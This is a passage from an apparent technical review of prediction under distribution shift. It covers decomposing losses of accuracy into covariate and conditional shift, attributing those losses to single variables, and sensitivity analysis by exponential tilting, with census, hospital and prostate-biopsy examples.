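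Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested the assumption on treatment effects instead of predictions. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result from the first site's data and the covariates of both, which included age, gender, education, income and political views. The 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than 95% of the results, even after doubly robust adjustment or entropy balancing. Sites that followed the same protocol still differed in ways the covariates did not capture. Jin et al. also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in the covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

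Their other main finding is more encouraging. On a standardised scale, the shift in Y given X was often smaller than the shift in X. This is consistent with the census results, because a large shift in X may barely reduce accuracy if the covariates that shifted have little to do with the errors, while a modest shift in Y given X can reduce it a lot. The laboratories were also trying to run identical experiments, so we would expect Y given X to differ less between them than between the economies of Puerto Rico and California.

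Jin and colleagues use the pattern to widen their prediction intervals. They assume that the unseen shift in Y given X is no stronger than the shift in X, which an analyst can measure without target outcomes. The resulting intervals covered the results as often as they should and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. The proof with two worlds still applies, so the unlabelled data cannot establish the bound, which is an assumption drawn from experience with similar studies. Jin and colleagues expect it to hold where populations differ through many small accidents of recruitment and setting, but not where someone has deliberately changed whom to recruit or how to run the study. The assumption therefore does not cover a hospital that adopts a new treatment or a bank that changes its lending rules.

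## Finding the cause of a loss of accuracy

Once a predictor is in use, outcomes from the target population may show that it makes more errors there than in the source. Covariate shift and conditional shift can both cause this, often together, and they require different repairs. Cai and colleagues devised a way to divide the increase in error between the two shifts. It suits an analyst who has enough labelled target cases to assess the predictor but too few to train a new one.

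### Three parts of a rise in error

Let m_S(x) and m_T(x) be the predictor's expected loss among people with covariates x in the source and in the target. We can compare the two only at values of x that occur in both populations, so the method compares them in a shared population, O. Adding and subtracting two averages over O gives

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = E_T[m_T(X)] − E_S[m_S(X)]

= (E_O[m_S(X)] − E_S[m_S(X)]) (source-to-shared term)

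\+ (E_O[m_T(X)] − E_O[m_S(X)]) (conditional term)

\+ (E_T[m_T(X)] − E_O[m_T(X)]) (shared-to-target term)

Only the covariates change in the first and last terms, and only the distribution of Y given X changes in the middle one. The averages over O cancel, so the sum is exact for any O. For O, Cai and colleagues use the overlap population with the two samples given equal total weight.

Suppose that in the target population, the fixed predictor from the three-cell example still errs on 10% of people in A and 20% in B, but on 50% in C instead of 30%.

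| Covariates | Y given X | Error rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 13.5% | |
| Overlap population | Source | 18.5% | +5.0 |
| Overlap population | Target | 21.9% | +3.4 |
| Target | Target | 37.0% | +15.1 |

To estimate the four error rates from data, the analyst does the following:

1. Average the losses on held-out source rows and on labelled target rows. This gives the first and last error rates.
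2. Train a domain classifier on the covariates and compute out-of-fold overlap scores e(x) for all these rows.
3. Give each source row the rebalanced overlap weight, (1 − e)/[(1 − π)(1 − e) + πe], and each target row the weight e/[(1 − π)(1 − e) + πe].
4. Take the weighted average loss in each sample, dividing by the total weight. This gives the two middle error rates.
5. Subtract each error rate from the next, and bootstrap the procedure to get standard errors.

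### Why overlap weights suit this task

The main objection to overlap weights for prediction was that they describe a population in which nobody will use the predictor. Here that population is only an intermediate step in comparing the real source with the real target. The minimum-variance theorem also fits this use better than the earlier one, because the conditional term is a difference in mean loss between two labelled groups. The theorem still assumes that the losses are equally noisy.

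The source and target weights both have an upper limit. In the three-cell example, 1,000 target rows have an effective sample size of 513, a little below the source's 570.

### The census experiments

Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data from 2018, with a random forest that predicts whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis. The table gives the three terms in percentage points, with bootstrap standard errors in brackets. It also gives the target accuracy before and after the repair they chose.

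| Source and target | Source-to-shared | Conditional | Shared-to-target | Repair | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) | Reweight | 69% to 80% |
| Only people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) | New data from all ages | 66% to 73% |

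In the first experiment, the model was 70% accurate in West Virginia. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so leaving education out made the distribution of Y given X differ between the states. The method correctly attributed the loss of accuracy to conditional shift, but it could not identify education as the cause. An analyst who had not removed education on purpose would have had to guess which variable was missing.

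In the second experiment, the shared-to-target term is more than twice the source-to-shared term. The paper's guidance is to collect new data when the shared-to-target term is large, but Cai and colleagues recommended reweighting because the source included people of all ages and the source-to-shared term was larger than in the experiment with only young people. Reweighting worked very well. They also acknowledge that the division between the two covariate terms may not mean much. It seems safer to add the two terms together, and to decide between reweighting and new data by counting the source rows in the part of the target that matters.

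The accuracies after repair are also hard to compare. Both age experiments used the general population as the target, but a model trained on reweighted, mostly young data reached 80%, while one trained on new data from all ages reached only 73%. Something besides the age mix, perhaps the amount of data, must have differed. Each experiment also tried only the recommended repair, so the results do not show that other repairs would have done worse.

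### Why adversarial adaptation did not help

The covariates in the sum can be any features of a case, including those a neural network has learned. Cai and colleagues used this to study a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that predict the outcome but make source and target cases hard to tell apart. They trained it to classify land use in satellite images. The source images were from before 2013, and the target images were from 2016 or later and covered a different mix of regions. DANN was no more accurate on the target than ordinary training.

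| Training | Source-to-shared | Conditional | Shared-to-target | Total fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

DANN cut the two covariate terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended, but the conditional term rose from zero to 5.3, with a standard error of 0.4. The network apparently lost information needed to keep the relation between features and labels the same when it discarded whatever distinguished the two periods. This is the risk described earlier for learned features that are not sufficient. A domain classifier alone would have missed the problem because the features looked well matched.

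### How much the answer depends on the method

Cai and colleagues repeated the census experiments with other shared populations. One, with density proportional to min(p_S, p_T), gave similar results. They formed another by pooling the source and target populations and dropping covariate values that were much rarer in one than in the other. The results then depended on the cut-off for "much rarer", so they advise against this choice.

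An analyst can also avoid using a shared population by changing the distribution of the covariates first and the distribution of Y given X second, or the reverse. The table shows the results of applying each method to the 23.5-point rise in error in the three-cell example.

| Method | Due to covariates | Due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap population | 20.1 | 3.4 |
| Shared population min(p_S, p_T) | 21.0 | 2.5 |
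| Pooled, dropping cells with a ratio below 0.05 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Pooled, dropping cells with a ratio below 0.1 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Change covariates first | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Change Y given X first | 22.5 | 1.0 |

All six sums are correct. The error rate in cell C is 20 points higher in the target, and each method multiplies this difference by the share of people over 70 in the population where it makes the comparison. That share is 17% in the overlap population, 60% in the target and 5% in the source.

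The 12.0-point figure is the most relevant to someone who has to use the predictor in the target, because the error there would be that much lower if Y given X had not changed. But it is poorly estimated, because it relies on importance weights and 50 source rows. Using the overlap population gives a more stable figure, but most of the conditional shift then falls in the shared-to-target term. Only 6.5 of that term's 15.1 points would remain if Y given X were the same in both populations. A small conditional term therefore does not rule out a large conditional shift where there are few source rows.

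If the classifier misses a difference in the covariates, the weighted samples still differ in that respect, and the method counts the effect as conditional shift. If it gives everyone the same score, all the weights are equal and the conditional term is the whole 23.5 points. Cai and colleagues recommend the usual checks of balance, overlap and calibration. They also advise fitting the classifier a little less smoothly than would be best for classification, but know of no reliable automatic way to choose how much less. Their census experiments used random forests with default settings, which often need recalibration.

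The method also requires labels from a representative sample of the target. It works for any average, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses it to compare average answers in a study of consumer panels simulated by language models. The method does not work directly for measures such as the F₁-score, which are not averages of a loss over individual cases.

### Tracing the loss to single variables

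Diagnosing conditional shift does not identify which variables are involved. Many methods for finding them use Shapley values, which come from game theory. The analyst changes the variables from source to target one at a time, records how much each change adds to the loss, and averages over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) explains that this averaging is necessary because the attribution depends on the order. In the three-cell example, where there are only two things to change, Y given X would get the average of 12.0 and 1.0, or 6.5 points. This average gives both orders equal weight, but it does not answer either of the questions that the separate figures answer.

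Several methods need a causal diagram to define what it means to change one variable alone. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines regression with reweighting so that the estimates can remain correct when some of the fitted models are wrong, but the diagram still has to be right. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies Shapley values to models that outline brain lesions, separating the effect of different scanners from the effect of radiologists marking lesions differently. A diagram is easier to defend in this setting because the scanner produces the image before anyone marks it.

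*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need a full diagram. The method first splits the loss of accuracy into a part due to the change in the covariates and a part due to the change in Y given X, without using a shared population. It then scores each set of variables by how well changing only those variables reproduces the pattern of gains and losses across different kinds of people. The score works like R², and Shapley values divide it among the variables.

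One test used a model that predicted readmission with 70% accuracy for general patients but only 53% for heart-failure patients. Most of the drop came from covariate shift. Nearly every variable's average differed significantly between the two groups, so comparing averages did not help find the cause. The method singled out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

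Average accuracy can hide a group for which the model has become much worse. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look for such groups with a method called SHIFT. The analyst sets the smallest group size and the smallest loss of accuracy that would matter. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test whether the group's loss is real, separately for covariate shift and conditional shift. It then tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss.

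Finding the cause this way takes a lot of labels. In a simulation with 8,000 rows from each population, SHIFT detected a conditional shift confined to one group in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for the two kernel tests used as comparisons. The second stage flags a variable when the test fails to reject it as an explanation, so a small sample can leave many variables flagged.

SHIFT's most useful result came from a readmission model that lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. The number of past emergency visits was the top explanation for both covariate shift and conditional shift. Singh and colleagues checked the records and found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate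 shift in any group.

Both teams also studied models that predict public health insurance coverage, trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found that the main cause was conditional shift and that income was by far the most important variable. Singh and colleagues found both kinds of shift and named demographics as the explanation. The disagreement may come from the setup, because an analysis can attribute the loss only to the variables or groups that the analyst chose to rank. Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which their ranking leaves out, while Singh and colleagues ranked five broad groups of variables.

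A better test of an attribution is whether acting on it improves performance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) proposes shifting the features identified as the cause back to their source values to see whether accuracy recovers. Singh and colleagues updated the insurance model only for the affected group, using only demographic variables. The AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everyone. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

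### Matching the repair to the cause

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Mostly covariate shift, with enough source rows like the target's | Try a richer model, or reweight and refit |
| Mostly covariate shift, with few source rows like the target's | Collect labelled cases of the kinds the source lacks |
| Conditional shift, with a plausible missing variable | Record that variable in both populations and refit |
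| Conditional shift, with no such variable | Label target cases and refit or recalibrate |
| One variable behind both kinds of shift | Check how each site defines and extracts it |

Repairs for covariate shift can fail even when covariate shift caused the loss of accuracy. The target may have more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, and refitting does not help with that. Comparing the predictor with a more flexible one on source cases, weighted to resemble the target, gives a rough idea of how much the predictor could improve.

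When the source has few people in a group, new labels for that group are worth collecting because they help under either kind of shift. In the three-cell example, an analyst who labels 200 target people over 70 can estimate their 50% error rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The analyst can also use those labels to refit the predictor, whether the error rose because of conditional shift or because the source had so few people of that age. Reweighting the 50 source rows would help only in the second case.

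### Sensitivity analysis when there are no target labels

Without target outcomes, none of these diagnoses is possible. The analyst can still ask how far Y given X would have to differ before a conclusion changed. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with an exponential tilt. For an outcome of 0 or 1, it assumes

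p_T(y | x) ∝ e^(ηy) p_S(y | x)

This multiplies everyone's odds of the outcome by e^η. Covariate shift corresponds to η = 0. If g(x) is the source probability of the outcome, the expected loss of a prediction f(x) in the target is

[e^η g(x) L(1, f(x)) + (1 − g(x)) L(0, f(x))] / [e^η g(x) + 1 − g(x)]

The analyst averages this over the target covariates for a range of values of η. The data cannot identify η, but each value implies an overall outcome rate in the target, which is easier to judge than η itself.

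The earlier model exactly predicts source risks of 5%, 20% and 40% in A, B and C. Under covariate shift, its Brier score in the target is 0.197. A clinic will use the model only if it scores below 0.25, the score from predicting 50% for everyone. The model fails this test once everyone's odds are about 2.1 times as high as in the source, which would raise the target's overall rate from 30.5% to about 47%. The clinic's managers can use the model with more confidence if they know that the rate is well below 47%, but they shouldn't rely on the estimate of 0.197 if they have no idea of the rate.

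The method was applied to a study of surgery for heart disease. The source patients had declined to join a randomised trial that the target patients had joined. In the source, 18.6% of patients died within ten years. Letting the target's rate range from half to double that figure gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25 and Brier scores from 0.11 to 0.27. The highest score is worse than that from predicting 50% for everyone, so the covariate-shift assumption matters a great deal for this model. Halving and doubling the rate is arbitrary, though, and more precise knowledge of the target's rate would give a narrower range.

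The more flexible estimator combines a loss model with weights, but it is only partly doubly robust. It still works if the model of who belongs to the source is wrong, but the model for g(x) must be right because the tilt depends on it. The tilt also assumes that the change multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A new treatment given only to people over 70 would violate that assumption, so an analyst who suspects such a change should tilt the risks in that group alone.

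*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* extends the tilt to sensitivity and specificity. If the target's overall outcome rate is known, it determines η, and the analysis gives a single estimate instead of a range.

### Weighting for both shifts at once

Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a known overall rate in a similar way to build a new decision rule, not just to assess an old one. Their model gives a person with covariates x the risk φ(θᵀx) in the source and φ(Δ + θᵀx) in the target. They estimate the curve φ and the coefficients θ from source outcomes, and Δ from the target's overall rate. If φ is the logistic curve, this model is the exponential tilt with η = Δ.

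Each source row then gets the product of two weights. One is the density ratio, which they estimate from the single number θᵀx instead of from all the covariates. The other is the ratio of the target probability to the source probability of the row's own outcome:

φ(Δ + θᵀx)/φ(θᵀx) if y = 1, and (1 − φ(Δ + θᵀx))/(1 − φ(θᵀx)) if y = 0

In the example where a preventive drug cuts the risk in cell C from 40% to 10%, the density ratio alone gives everyone over 70 a weight of 12. The correct weights are 3 for those with the outcome and 18 for those without it. Assuming an equal shift for everyone, which put the estimated risk in C at 17%, gives weights of about 5 and 17. These are much closer to the correct weights than 12 for both, even though the assumption is wrong.

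Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 743 men who had prostate biopsies, 94 of them Black. They used the whole group to build rules for detecting high-grade cancer while limiting false positives. They then applied the rules to the Black patients, who had higher cancer marker levels and had high-grade cancer more often.

| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate, unadjusted | Actual rate, adjusted | Cancers detected, unadjusted | Cancers detected, adjusted |
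|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 69% | 51% |
| 20% | 41% | 19% | 83% | 68% |
| 30% | 53% | 32% | 92% | 76% |

The adjustment brought false positives close to the intended limits by flagging fewer men, so it also missed more cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the limits were right for these patients. The detection rates are imprecise because only about 24 of the Black patients had high-grade cancer.

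A simpler method that matched the averages, spreads and several quantiles of the covariates did nearly as well. The main comparison did not include density-ratio weights alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from modelling the change in Y given X.
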